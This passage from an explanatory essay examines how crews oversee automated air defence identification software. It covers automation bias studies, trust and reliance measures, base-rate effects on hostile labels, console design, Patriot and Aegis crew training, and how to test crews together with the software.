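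Another unit may have better evidence than the one firing. In 1988 the frigate near the Vincennes judged the airliner harmless but could not directly stop the cruiser's missiles. In 2024 people called by voice for units to stop firing, and others ignored or did not hear them. A data message that attached "we believe this is friendly" to the track would be harder to miss than another voice call on a busy radio. It could also suspend automatic fire at that track and require the firing unit to approve the engagement again.

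Full authority to veto another unit's shots is harder to justify. The distant unit may be looking at a different aircraft under the same track number, and it will not suffer if the target turns out to be a missile. The software has to match whatever rule is chosen. If the orders let a crew refuse to fire but the launcher takes commands directly from the headquarters computer, the crew has no override.

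### Referring doubtful tracks to a person

A fixed division of labour can fail when the number of tracks rises. Kaza and colleagues tested a more flexible arrangement, in which the machine classified most objects and passed some to a person. An overloaded person could not pass objects back to the machine.

Participants clicked on moving dots on a simulated radar screen to see details such as speed, altitude, origin and identification response, then followed a decision tree to label the object hostile or non-hostile. Following the tree perfectly would catch 87 percent of hostile objects and wrongly flag 4.6 percent of the others. The machine used a simpler tree that caught 81 percent and wrongly flagged 18 percent.

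The first experiment measured how accuracy fell with workload, using 28 volunteers who worked through 24 two-minute rounds with 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects. In the second, 15 other volunteers worked with the machine on batches of 30 objects, and the researchers compared two ways of choosing which objects to refer. A "blind" policy always referred seven objects at random. An "optimal" policy ranked the objects by how much a referral would reduce the expected penalty for mistakes, then chose how many to refer. The researchers set the penalty at 8 for a false alarm and 12 for a missed hostile object.

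With those costs, the value of referring an object is

$$R = \min\{8(1-p),\ 12p\} - \left[\,8(1-p)\,f + 12p\,(1-t)\,\right]$$

Here $p$ is the machine's estimate of the chance that the object is hostile, $t$ is the share of hostile objects that the person catches at the current workload, and $f$ is the share of harmless ones that the person wrongly flags. The first term is the expected loss if the machine decides, and the bracket is the expected loss if the person does. For a person who follows the tree perfectly, when $p$ is 40 percent, the machine's expected loss is 4.8 and the person's is about 0.8, so a referral lowers the expected loss by about 4. When $p$ is 95 percent, the machine's expected loss is only 0.4 and the person's is about 1.5, so a referral would make the expected result worse.

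The optimal policy produced lower costs than the blind one, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (paired t-test, $t = 25.61$, $p = 1.6 \times 10^{-12}$). In separate computer simulations it cut costs by at least 15 percent. Across 12 rounds the blind policy referred 84 objects and the optimal policy between 70 and 100, so the gain came mostly from choosing better objects to refer. Another policy, which chose objects carefully but always referred the same number, did almost as well in the simulations. A steady workload is easier for a real crew to plan for and may be less tiring.

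Several features of the study limit what a weapons designer can learn from it. The participants were paid members of the public, with a median age of about 25, and were not under fire. The researchers excluded anyone who finished less than 55 percent of the tasks, which removed ten of the first 28 people and probably made human performance look better than it was. Under the penalties they chose for errors, 8 and 12, the best strategy was to label an object hostile once the chance of that reached 40 percent, which would be a reckless rule for firing near an airline route.

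The effect of workload arose because the experiment's software labelled objects more or less by coin toss when people ran out of time. The researchers found that their measurements fit fairly well with a simple model in which a person completes ten objects in two minutes and the rest are labelled by chance. For 15 objects, the model predicts that about 75 percent of hostile ones are caught and about 20 percent of the others are wrongly flagged, which is worse than the machine on both counts. In a weapon, the leftover tracks would instead get the default, so the choice between approval and veto would determine what kind of mistakes an overloaded crew made.

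Referral has a more basic weakness as a safeguard. The machine refers only low-confidence classifications to the crew, so it does not refer mistakes made with high confidence. If the software in Kuwait had classified the Tornado as a missile with high confidence, this kind of scheme would not have sent the decision to the crew. A designer could also refer some high-confidence cases, chosen at random or because a mistake would be especially bad, but each would take the place of a low-confidence one.

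### When an override makes results worse

Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can add errors of its own. Suppose the software labels 100 tracks hostile, but five of them are friendly aircraft. An operator's overrides save four of the five friendly aircraft but also let ten of the 95 attackers through. Overriding is then worthwhile only if shooting down a friendly aircraft is more than 2.5 times as bad as missing an attacker.

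Suppose engineers improve the software until 99 of the 100 labels are right, but the operator is no better than before. The operator would on average save fewer than one friendly aircraft and still let about ten attackers through. The override would be worthwhile only if shooting down a friendly aircraft were about 13 times as bad as letting an attacker through. An override that helps with mediocre software can therefore do harm once the software improves, unless the operator also becomes more selective.

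These averages don't justify removing the override, because errors tend to cluster. When an enemy is jamming the radar or an IFF system has failed, software that is usually right 99 times in 100 may be wrong half the time. An operator who almost never intervenes on ordinary days may be indispensable then. Recognizing these conditions is difficult, and displaying the software's confidence may or may not help.

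Some overrides also do more harm than others when the operator is wrong. If the operator cancels an engagement outright and the target is a real missile, the missile gets through. Holding one track for a few seconds gives the radar time to update it, which might have saved the Tornado. A console could offer the short hold as the ordinary response to doubt and display how many seconds remain before the last useful launch. It could reserve outright cancellation for cases where the operator has positive evidence that the aircraft is friendly.

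## Matching operators' trust to the system's reliability

A five-second hold on a doubtful track helps only if the operator doubts the right tracks. An operator who trusts every label will never use the hold, while one who trusts none will use it even on real missiles. To check whether a crew's trust is calibrated, a test team needs ways to measure both that trust and how much trust the system's reliability justifies.

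### Stated trust and actual reliance

John Lee and Katrina See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Many researchers use this definition, which *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* quotes. The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people. A questionnaire might ask a Patriot operator to rate "I trust the identification software" from 1 to 5. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) sort the existing methods into self-reports like this one, observations of behaviour, and physiological measures such as heart rate.

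People's ratings of a system often don't match how they use it. *In human–machine trust* describes one experiment in which people's estimates of a decision aid's reliability did not match their use of it, and another that led researchers to coin the term "trust reliance paradox" for the gap. A crew might rate the software 4 out of 5 and still check every label, or rate it 2 and approve everything because they have no time to check.

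Behaviour can mislead too. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that two people may make the same decision to rely on a machine while one thinks highly of it and the other does not. A Canadian flight-test programme provides an example of the reverse, in which a pilot took control without having lost confidence in the machine's safety. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, plotted the crew's trust in an autopilot against the level of trust they needed to leave it in control. During take-off and landing the required level rose, and the test pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengaged the autopilot. On the ground, where the risk was low, the pilot sometimes took over simply because the autopilot taxied too gently. Anyone counting takeovers would have recorded distrust. (The curves are only illustrative, since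 five crew members drew them up afterwards from videos and flight data.)

For a weapon, operators' reliance on the software matters more than their attitude towards it, because an attitude does harm only when it affects a firing decision. Reliance is also easier to record in service. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* notes that questionnaires are too intrusive for real operations. An operator facing incoming missiles would have no time to fill one in.

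To measure reliance properly, a test team has to record the operator's own answer before showing the software's. If the two agree from the start, the team cannot tell from the final answer whether the operator relied on the software or would have given the same answer alone. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore restricts its measures of appropriate reliance to cases where the operator and the software initially disagree.

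Suppose an operator labels 100 tracks friendly or hostile, then sees the software's labels and disagrees with 20 of them. The software is right about 12 of the 20, and the operator switches to its answer on nine of those. The operator is right about the other eight, but gives way on two. Several measures are possible:

- The agreement fraction is 91 percent, because the final labels match the software's on 91 of the 100 tracks.
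- The switch fraction is 55 percent, because the operator gave way in 11 of the 20 disagreements.
- When the software was right, the operator followed it in 9 of 12 disagreements, or 75 percent.
- When the operator was right, he or she held firm in 6 of 8 disagreements, also 75 percent.

Only the last two measures separate good reliance from bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. This operator over-relied twice and under-relied three times. An operator who always accepted the system's advice would have a perfect score for following right advice and zero for resisting wrong advice. A training course that aimed to raise the switch fraction would push crews toward accepting all advice, right or wrong.

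When people answer with a number instead of a label, researchers can measure their reliance on a machine with the "weight of advice", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people shift toward the machine's answer. If an officer first puts the chance that a track is hostile at 30 percent, the software puts it at 90 percent, and the officer then settles on 60 percent, the weight is one half. Whether that is too much depends on how often the tracks that the software rates at 90 percent turn out to be hostile.

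### How much a hostile label is worth

Consider an invented classifier that looks very good on paper. It flags 95 percent of hostile tracks as hostile, and it wrongly flags only 2 percent of friendly and civilian ones. During a quiet week it examines 1,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile. It flags 9.5 of the hostile tracks on average, along with 19.8 of the 990 others. The chance that a flagged track really is hostile is therefore

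$$\frac{0.95 \times 10}{0.95 \times 10 + 0.02 \times 990} = \frac{9.5}{29.3} \approx 32\%$$

The classifier labels about 98 percent of all tracks correctly, yet two out of three tracks it labels hostile are harmless. Harmless tracks far outnumber real attackers, so even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones. An officer who has read "98 percent accurate" in the manufacturer's brochure and approves every flag will order about 20 wrong engagements.

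The same software deserves much more trust during a mass attack, as the table shows.

| Hostile tracks in 1,000 | Hostile tracks flagged | Harmless tracks flagged | Chance that a flagged track is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 20 | 5% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |

The classifier is the same in every row. A crew that learned its habits in exercises full of simulated missiles would trust the classifier as much as the bottom row justifies, even in the conditions of the second row. Patriot crews faced that mismatch over Iraq in 2003.

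The right amount of trust also differs between the software's two answers. In the quiet week the classifier leaves about 971 tracks unflagged, with an average of only 0.5 hostile tracks among them. An operator can therefore accept "not hostile" almost without checking, while treating "hostile" as a reason to look closer. A single score for "trust in the system" would hide this difference by averaging the operator's trust in the two answers.

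The outcome then depends on how well the operator checks the flags. An operator who catches 80 percent of the false ones leaves about 4 wrong engagements, while one who catches 30 percent leaves 14. Rejecting every flag would prevent every wrong engagement but let all ten attackers through, so minimum trust is no better a goal than maximum trust. Closer scrutiny can also lead a careful operator to reject true flags, and rejecting one in ten would let about one more attacker through.

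#### Two checks that use the same data

These sums assume that the operator can spot the software's mistakes equally well whatever caused them. This assumption often fails because the operator and the software may depend on the same sensor. Suppose 15 of the 20 false flags come from a faulty IFF receiver, which shows no reply from aircraft that did reply. An operator who checks these flags on the IFF display will also see no reply, and will accept all 15. The operator still catches four of the other five, so 16 wrong engagements remain instead of 4, even though the operator is as skilled as before and spends the same time checking.

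An inspector watching the operator and the software might conclude that they had reached the same judgement independently. A test that adds random labelling errors would also miss the problem, because the IFF display would still be correct and the operator would do well. The test team has to corrupt the data that the operator and the software share, then count the errors that get past both. If the operator catches far fewer errors in this test, checking the same screen more carefully will not fix the problem. The operator needs evidence from another source, such as a published flight plan, a second radar or a call to another unit.

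### Who follows the machine and who ignores it

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, raised the problem early for military software in a 2004 conference paper, *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*. She argued that once a computer has offered a solution, people tend to disregard contrary information or stop looking for it, and that time pressure can make this worse. She advised against high levels of automation in air traffic control and military command because no decision aid there could be perfectly reliable. Like much of the research that followed, her paper drew mainly on aviation, so it left open how people would respond to AI advice on a military task.

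#### The nine-country study

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied that question in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) with about 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each from Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, South Korea, Japan, Australia and the United States. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each was friendly or enemy. They then usually received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some read that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training", others that it was still being tested.

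People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. They suggest that novices are wary of AI, people with some exposure rely on it too much, and experts are more balanced.

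The curve shows who was easiest to persuade, which is weaker evidence of automation bias than that reading suggests. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time, and they counted a switch to a right answer the same as a switch to a wrong one. A separate result comes closer to measuring calibration. Among the people least confident in their own ability, accuracy rose with AI background from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent, which suggests that the more knowledgeable ones were better at choosing when to switch.

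Self-confidence also mattered. Participants who had got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect practice score. A skilled weapon operator will resist bad advice more often, but may also resist good advice when the radar picture is unlike anything in training.

#### The West Point study

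*What is Human in Judgment?*, by Kahn and colleagues, reports how cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers, performed on the same task in May 2025. The director of a compulsory course emailed 529 cadets, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 completed the survey. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the nine-country sample aged 25 or under who had attended university.

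All participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten timed rounds, five easier and five harder. The harder pictures completely hid one of the three features, so participants could not always work out the right answer. The researchers therefore based the main comparison only on the easier rounds in which the advice came from an AI.

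| Outcome | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of wrong-advice rounds only (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to right AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 229 of 516 (44.4%) | 718 of 1,592 (45.1%) |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The 3.9 percent is a share of all rounds, including those with correct advice, in which nobody could be misled. The 8.3 percent (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) is the better estimate of how often a cadet will accept a wrong label.

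The two groups appear to have rejected correct advice about equally often, but this result is harder to interpret. The researchers counted any failure to switch answers as a rejection, which seems to include cadets who already agreed with the advice. Most of these "rejections" were probably cadets who had the right answer and kept it. If the advice was correct in about half the rounds, cadets rejected it in 229 of roughly 258 rounds, or almost nine times in ten. So high a rate of real rejection is hard to believe of people who had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The published totals don't show whether the two groups were equally averse to algorithms.

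The cadets were also much better at the task before they received any advice. The public identified only 52 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. People who cannot tell the aircraft apart have good reason to accept help, so some of what the study counts as automation bias may be sensible behaviour. A gap between the groups remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

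The groups also differed in other ways, which makes it difficult to attribute the difference in their results to the academy's teaching. The public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and many people became familiar with AI tools in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that the task does not depend on knowledge of technology. The cadets had also volunteered, and were more likely to be men and to study science or engineering.

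Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds against 4.6), but the description made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and an armed force would want this response if the description were true. In the experiment, however, the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the untested one, and participants received no feedback during the timed rounds that could have shown them this. The cadets therefore based their trust on the description alone. A crew that relied on a manufacturer's certificate in the same way would be well calibrated only to the extent that the certificate was accurate.

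The study also tested only one form of automation bias, which is following wrong advice. It did not test the other, which is missing a problem because the system gives no alert. Participants always had a picture to judge, but an air defence crew may get no alert about a missile because the software has dropped it as clutter.

#### Israeli personnel and a copy of a real system

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a decision support system used in military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. This is the opposite of what critics of targeting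 software expect. The difference was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

The military sample was much larger than West Point's, and the interface was more realistic. The result counts against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes. But the experiment compared two sources of advice, and people who deferred too readily to both would have shown no bias toward the machine. Participants also had no quota and no queue of 400 nominations. Shereshevsky himself calls it a single study with clear limitations and wants research on what makes reliance rise or fall. Time pressure and a long run of correct recommendations are obvious conditions to study.

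#### What officers say they would trust

For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed a more senior group, officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. They read descriptions of imaginary AI systems in a war against a major power and said how much they trusted each one. Lushenko varied nine features at random, such as the system's precision and its effect on civilian casualties. This method, called a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature matters when the others vary too.

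On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for moderately precise ones. It was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Expected harm to civilians had the largest effect, lowering trust to 0.47 at the highest level of casualties. International regulation raised trust, while adoption of the same technology by China or Russia made no clear difference.

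Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, and they do not represent the US military as a whole, according to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. Lushenko repeated the survey with almost 500 cadets from university officer-training programmes. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept a less accurate system, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission. This seems at odds with the caution of the West Point cadets, though Lushenko's survey asked for opinions, while the West Point study observed people's choices.

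Both of Lushenko's surveys measure how much trust people think a system deserves when they are shown its precision and casualty figures. An officer who distrusts fully autonomous strikes may still, during a night shift, approve a target the system has marked as hostile without checking its altitude. The surveys are therefore more useful for predicting which systems officers will resist adopting than which wrong labels they will accept.

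### What a display can do about reliance

Designers can try to better calibrate operators' trust through the console. Researchers have tested several ways to do this, mostly on civilians, pilots or paid online volunteers, and hardly at all on air defence crews.

**Showing the system's confidence.** The best evidence from a comparable job comes from a 2006 aviation study by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter. They tested a decision aid that helps pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots flew approaches in a simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, which could not help them decide which particular recommendation to doubt. The others also saw the aid's confidence, updated as the situation changed. This second group had fewer stalls caused by ice and was more willing to reverse a first response that was not working.

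Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found a limit to this in a 2020 experiment in which people predicted strangers' incomes with help from a model. Confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the model's reliability, but the decisions people made with the model did not become more accurate. The researchers suggest that people also need knowledge the model lacks. If an operator has only the data the software has already used, a confidence score of 60 percent shows that the software's answer may be wrong but doesn't help the operator find a better one.

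If the classifier displays "95 percent" because it flags 95 percent of hostile tracks, the operator will probably read it as the chance that this track is hostile, which in the quiet week is 32 percent. The console should display that chance instead, and engineers would have to update it as the mix of traffic changes. No software can calculate it exactly, because nobody knows how many attackers are coming, but a rough range based on the day's traffic would still mislead operators less than a precise detection rate.

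**Showing the data behind a label.** In the Israeli experiments, participants given more detailed information became as willing to act on the software's advice as on an analyst's. According to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), such information also promoted more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations. This is the most direct evidence from military personnel, but the greater willingness to act on the software's advice is an improvement only if that advice is as good as the analyst's.

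A list of sources lets the operator check the software's label, but an explanation of why the software chose it may persuade the operator without helping them check it. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which concluded that the measures that best reduce automation bias are those that lead people to verify the output independently. It also concluded that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For example, "Hostile because it is fast and descending" would have sounded convincing about a Tornado coming in to land, whereas "No IFF reply; last contact with headquarters 40 minutes ago" gives the crew something to investigate.

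**Flagging failed sensors.** None of these experiments tested this measure, but the accidents and a simple calculation support it. Suppose again that 10 tracks in 1,000 are hostile, that hostile aircraft never give a friendly reply, and that working IFF gets a reply from 98 percent of the others. A missing reply then raises the chance that a track is hostile from 1 percent to about 34 percent. If the ship's own receiver has failed and nobody replies, the chance stays at 1 percent. If the console shows "no reply" in both cases, even a vigilant operator can't tell them apart and may misjudge the track. When the receiver fails, the console should instead show "IFF unavailable", remove the missing reply from the software's calculation, and mark every label that had depended on it. All three steps would have helped the crew of the Gettysburg.

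An intermittent fault is harder to flag than a dead receiver, because the equipment may report no fault. One way to detect it is to compare the receiver's results with what the crew already knows. If a ship's own helicopter is two miles away with its transponder on and its replies stop appearing, the receiver is more likely to be at fault than the transponder. Software could run this comparison continuously on aircraft whose identity is known.

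**Asking for the operator's view first.** Operators who must choose a label before seeing the software's have to examine the evidence, and any disagreement between the two labels shows them what to recheck. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021 with 199 people who were choosing ingredients for healthier meals. Making people decide first was one of several "cognitive forcing" measures, which together reduced over-reliance on wrong AI advice compared with simply adding explanations. Participants' least favorite designs were the ones that helped most. Everyone in the West Point and nine-country studies answered first, so those studies offer no comparison that would show whether doing so helps.

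In air defence, an operator with 11 seconds per track can barely classify it once, let alone twice, first without advice and then with it. A console could prompt for the operator's classification before showing the software's on only a few tracks, those where the software's confidence is low or a mistake would be especially serious, such as tracks near an airline route. These prompts should stop when many missiles are arriving.

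**Varying the work.** People who only monitor a system gradually stop checking it. In 1996 Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy had volunteers fly a simulator while automation monitored the engines. After briefly doing the engine task by hand, the volunteers were better at spotting the automation's failures when it resumed. A battery's crew could do something similar in quiet hours by labelling every tenth track by hand. The experiment involved engine gauges rather than aircraft. In a heavy raid the extra labelling would do more harm than good, so the commander needs to be able to switch it off.

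### Why rare errors are the hardest to catch

All these measures have to counter operators' tendency to check less when a system works well. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors when the software was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who sees a false label every day keeps looking for the next one, but after months without one, checking seems only to cause delay.

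Suppose engineers improve the classifier from the quiet week so that it wrongly flags 2 in 10,000 harmless tracks instead of 2 in 100. In 5,000 tracks, it would flag about 48 hostile ones and one harmless one. An operator who approved every flag without checking it would be right 98 percent of the time, and a supervisor who saw only the approvals could not tell that operator from a careful one.

The more reliable classifier is still an improvement even if the operator now catches none of its errors. The battery would then make one wrong engagement in 5,000 tracks, compared with about 20 for the old classifier with a careful operator. Making software less reliable to keep people alert would be a mistake. The danger is in assuming that the operator still catches errors at the old rate. If a safety case multiplies one false flag in 5,000 tracks by a 20 percent chance that the operator misses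 it, the resulting estimate of one wrong engagement in 25,000 tracks depends on a check that the operator may no longer provide.

Some critics conclude that the final human check deserves less weight. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that late overrides are the least trustworthy way to fix an algorithm's errors, because they come when time is shortest and uncertainty greatest. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports that people working with AI often do worse than the AI would alone. Both points support preventing errors earlier, through better data and narrower limits on automatic fire, more than they support removing the operator, who may still be needed if a sensor fails.

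Gaube and colleagues distinguish ways in which oversight can reduce harm, including error detection and synergy, which suit different conditions. In error detection, a person finds the machine's mistakes and decides whether to override them. Synergy also requires the person to accept the machine's output when it is right, ideally so that the two together do better than either would alone. With a highly reliable classifier, an operator who reviews every label in search of synergy will mostly add errors. The operator can do more good by watching for signs that the classifier is operating outside the conditions in which it proved reliable, such as a receiver that has stopped supplying data, a type of aircraft the classifier has not encountered before, or five hostile labels in a minute on an airline route.

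## Training the crew and testing whether its control is real

Operators can notice that a receiver has stopped supplying data only if they have learned what its data normally look like. Hawley, the Army psychologist who studied the 2003 Patriot losses, concluded after more than 35 years of work on Patriot that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system". A crew without this kind of knowledge can still press a button to approve or stop a shot, but it has no grounds for departing from what the software proposes.

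American air defence units had worked for roughly 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control", but it did not prevent this. Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined the term. Developers and commanders could claim to meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the console. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) defined the term more strictly, to mean that soldiers decide whether to fire by conscious problem solving rather than by going along with whatever the system recommends.

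### How Patriot crews came to rely on automatic mode

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an early-1970s system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. When Patriot was first fielded in the 1980s, the Army's guidance was not to use automatic mode.

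That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when the mode appeared to work against Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to Hawley, the Army then trained operators less and staffed crews with less experienced people. Kahn and colleagues report that official guidance had made automatic engagement the default by 2002, in their study of automation bias for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

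Hawley had warned against this course in a 1992 working paper. After the 2003 losses, the general commanding Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence, asked him how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

### Routine drill and adaptive expertise

*Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) distinguishes routine expertise from adaptive expertise. A crew with routine expertise performs well when things are as they appear. A crew with adaptive expertise can also recognise that a situation is not ordinary, stop following the drill and work out what is going on.

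Suppose a crew has practised one sequence many times: a red symbol appears, the operator sends an IFF challenge, no reply comes, and the crew fires. A routine crew may do this flawlessly in 12 seconds, while an adaptive crew might notice that no aircraft has replied for ten minutes and ask whether its own equipment has failed.

Hawley and Mares explain the difference with the psychologist Gary Klein's model of fast decisions. In this model, experienced people under time pressure match what they see to a pattern they have met before, recall what they did then, and quickly imagine whether it would work now. They rarely list options and score them. Operators who have only seen correct hostile labels have no pattern for a wrong one. The Army's inquiry into the 2003 losses criticised pre-war training for "rote drills", which leave operators without that pattern.

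A few surprises in the drills are not enough, because trainees recognise a scenario after about three uses and start to game it. A crew that has rehearsed the 2003 accidents may also miss a new error because it is looking out for the old ones. Hawley and Mares recommend a steady supply of new and harder scenarios, with immediate feedback on why each decision was right or wrong.

The psychologist Donald Norman estimated that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert in any complex activity. One Patriot battalion required new soldiers to qualify for a medium-intensity air battle within 180 days of arrival and for a high-intensity one within 270. Even at 48 hours a week, 270 days gives only about 1,850 hours. People in the air defence community described the 180-day certificate as a learner's permit.

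The 5,000-hour figure is a rule of thumb not derived from Patriot crews, so a comparison with similar jobs is more persuasive. Israel required at least 31 months of training and unit experience before fully certifying a Patriot tactical control officer, and American controllers of long-distance air traffic needed 28 to 40 months. The Israeli requirement suggests that another user of the same weapon thought nine months far too short, though it does not prove that Israeli officers make fewer mistakes.

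### What the Army changed after 2003

In October 2004, Hawley's team advised the Army to redefine operators' roles so that soldiers really supervised the system, and to reconsider how much expertise the job required. The Defense Science Board similarly recommended that Patriot move toward a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy and that crews train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

The Army accepted part of this. In 2017 Hawley credited it with recognising that the system is not always right, which he thought was perhaps the most important change. The Army also added oversight of engagement decisions along the chain of command, included events like those of 2003 in training, and taught operators how to question a label.

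However, the Army did not substantially lengthen the training, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. In 2005 and 2006, a unit prepared to test new software that the Army had developed to correct Patriot's problems in Iraq. Hawley and Mares saw the unit complete its training events without reaching the performance objectives. Hawley writes that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in later tests of software upgrades, particularly when events did not go as planned.

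The interviews that Drzymala and colleagues published in 2019 suggest progress but also remaining gaps. Most soldiers said that the Army's emphasis on the consequences would keep them from simply giving in to the system when deciding to fire. But people are poor judges of how uncritical they are, and the same soldiers said they had taught themselves much of what they knew about the system, particularly on deployment. Vigilance was also hard to train at home, because crews rarely monitored the system for long stretches except on deployment, where they typically worked shifts of 12 to 24 hours.

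Drzymala and colleagues also found that Army evaluations often graded crews on the outcome of an exercise, such as whether they destroyed the missile and spared the friendly aircraft. Under that scoring, a crew that never questions the software gets full marks whenever the software is right. The researchers recommended standard measures of the underlying skills, applied the same way to every crew.

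### Patriot crews and Aegis crews

Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis because the two systems have very similar automatic functions. They describe the Army's approach as biased toward the system and the Navy's as biased toward the human.

| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Automatic engagement as the default (2002) | Preference for decisions by people |
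| Identification | Small crew that tended to accept the software's label | Several qualified sailors, who can identify tracks by hand even in automatic mode |
| Training | "Rote drills", according to the Army's inquiry | Warnings that equipment may be faulty; training that never ends |

They conclude that an organisation can build automation bias into its crews or guard against it, but that neither approach removes the risk. Their example of a Navy failure is the Vincennes, though they repeat the mistaken claim that Aegis had identified the airliner.

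Their paper appeared in November 2024, a month before the Gettysburg shot down a Navy jet. The findings on that accident partly weaken the contrast. The Navy's approach depends on sailors who distrust their equipment and check each other. The Gettysburg's crew trusted a failing IFF system and did too little to back each other up. The Navy had less excuse than most, because it had learned from more than ten years of research after the Vincennes that ships must train whole teams as well as individuals.

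The two services' manuals may still differ as much as Kahn and colleagues say, but the Gettysburg case casts doubt on how well a manual predicts the behaviour of a crew that has spent most of the past six weeks away from its group. A reviewer who wants to know how a crew behaves therefore has to watch it work. The accidents cannot settle which service's approach is safer either, because each service has had only a few and nobody has published how many correct decisions its crews made in between.

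### Testing the crew and the system together

The most informative test compares the software alone with the software and a crew. Testers first run a set of simulated raids in which the software fires by itself, then run the same raids with trained crews at real consoles disconnected from the launchers. If there are at least as many wrong engagements with the crews as without them, the weapon is automatic in practice, whatever its mode is called.

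Each raid should mix attackers with airliners and friendly aircraft coming home, because those are hard to tell apart. The testers then add faults.

| Condition | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Planted identification error | The software labels a descending friendly jet as a missile | Whether the crew checks labels against other evidence |
| Failed sensor | The IFF receiver stops working without an alarm | Whether the crew mistakes a fault for hostile behaviour |
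| Lost link | Contact with headquarters drops two minutes before an attack | Whether the crew knows what it may do alone |
| Fatigue | The only error comes ten hours into a quiet shift | Whether anyone is still checking |
| Shift change | A doubtful track appears just before the handover | Whether the doubt reaches the next crew |
| Pressure from above | A commander orders fire on a track that has just sent a friendly reply | Whether an operator dares to refuse |

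The crews should come from ordinary units, since a hand-picked crew shows only what the best people can do. They can be told that the software may be wrong, but not when. The people who score them should come from outside both their unit and the office buying the weapon.

The proportion of errors also matters, because crews will check more when one label in ten is wrong than they would after months of correct labels. Some sessions should therefore last many hours and contain a single error. They are expensive, but only sessions this long can test whether an operator is still paying attention when a rare mistake comes.

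### What to measure

Testers need to count both the wrong engagements a crew stops and the correct ones it stops by mistake. In an invented example, each crew faces 200 proposed engagements, 20 of which are wrong.

| Crew | Wrong engagements stopped (of 20) | Right engagements wrongly stopped (of 180) | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Checks selectively | 16 | 4 | 96% |
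| Doubts everything | 19 | 60 | 70% |

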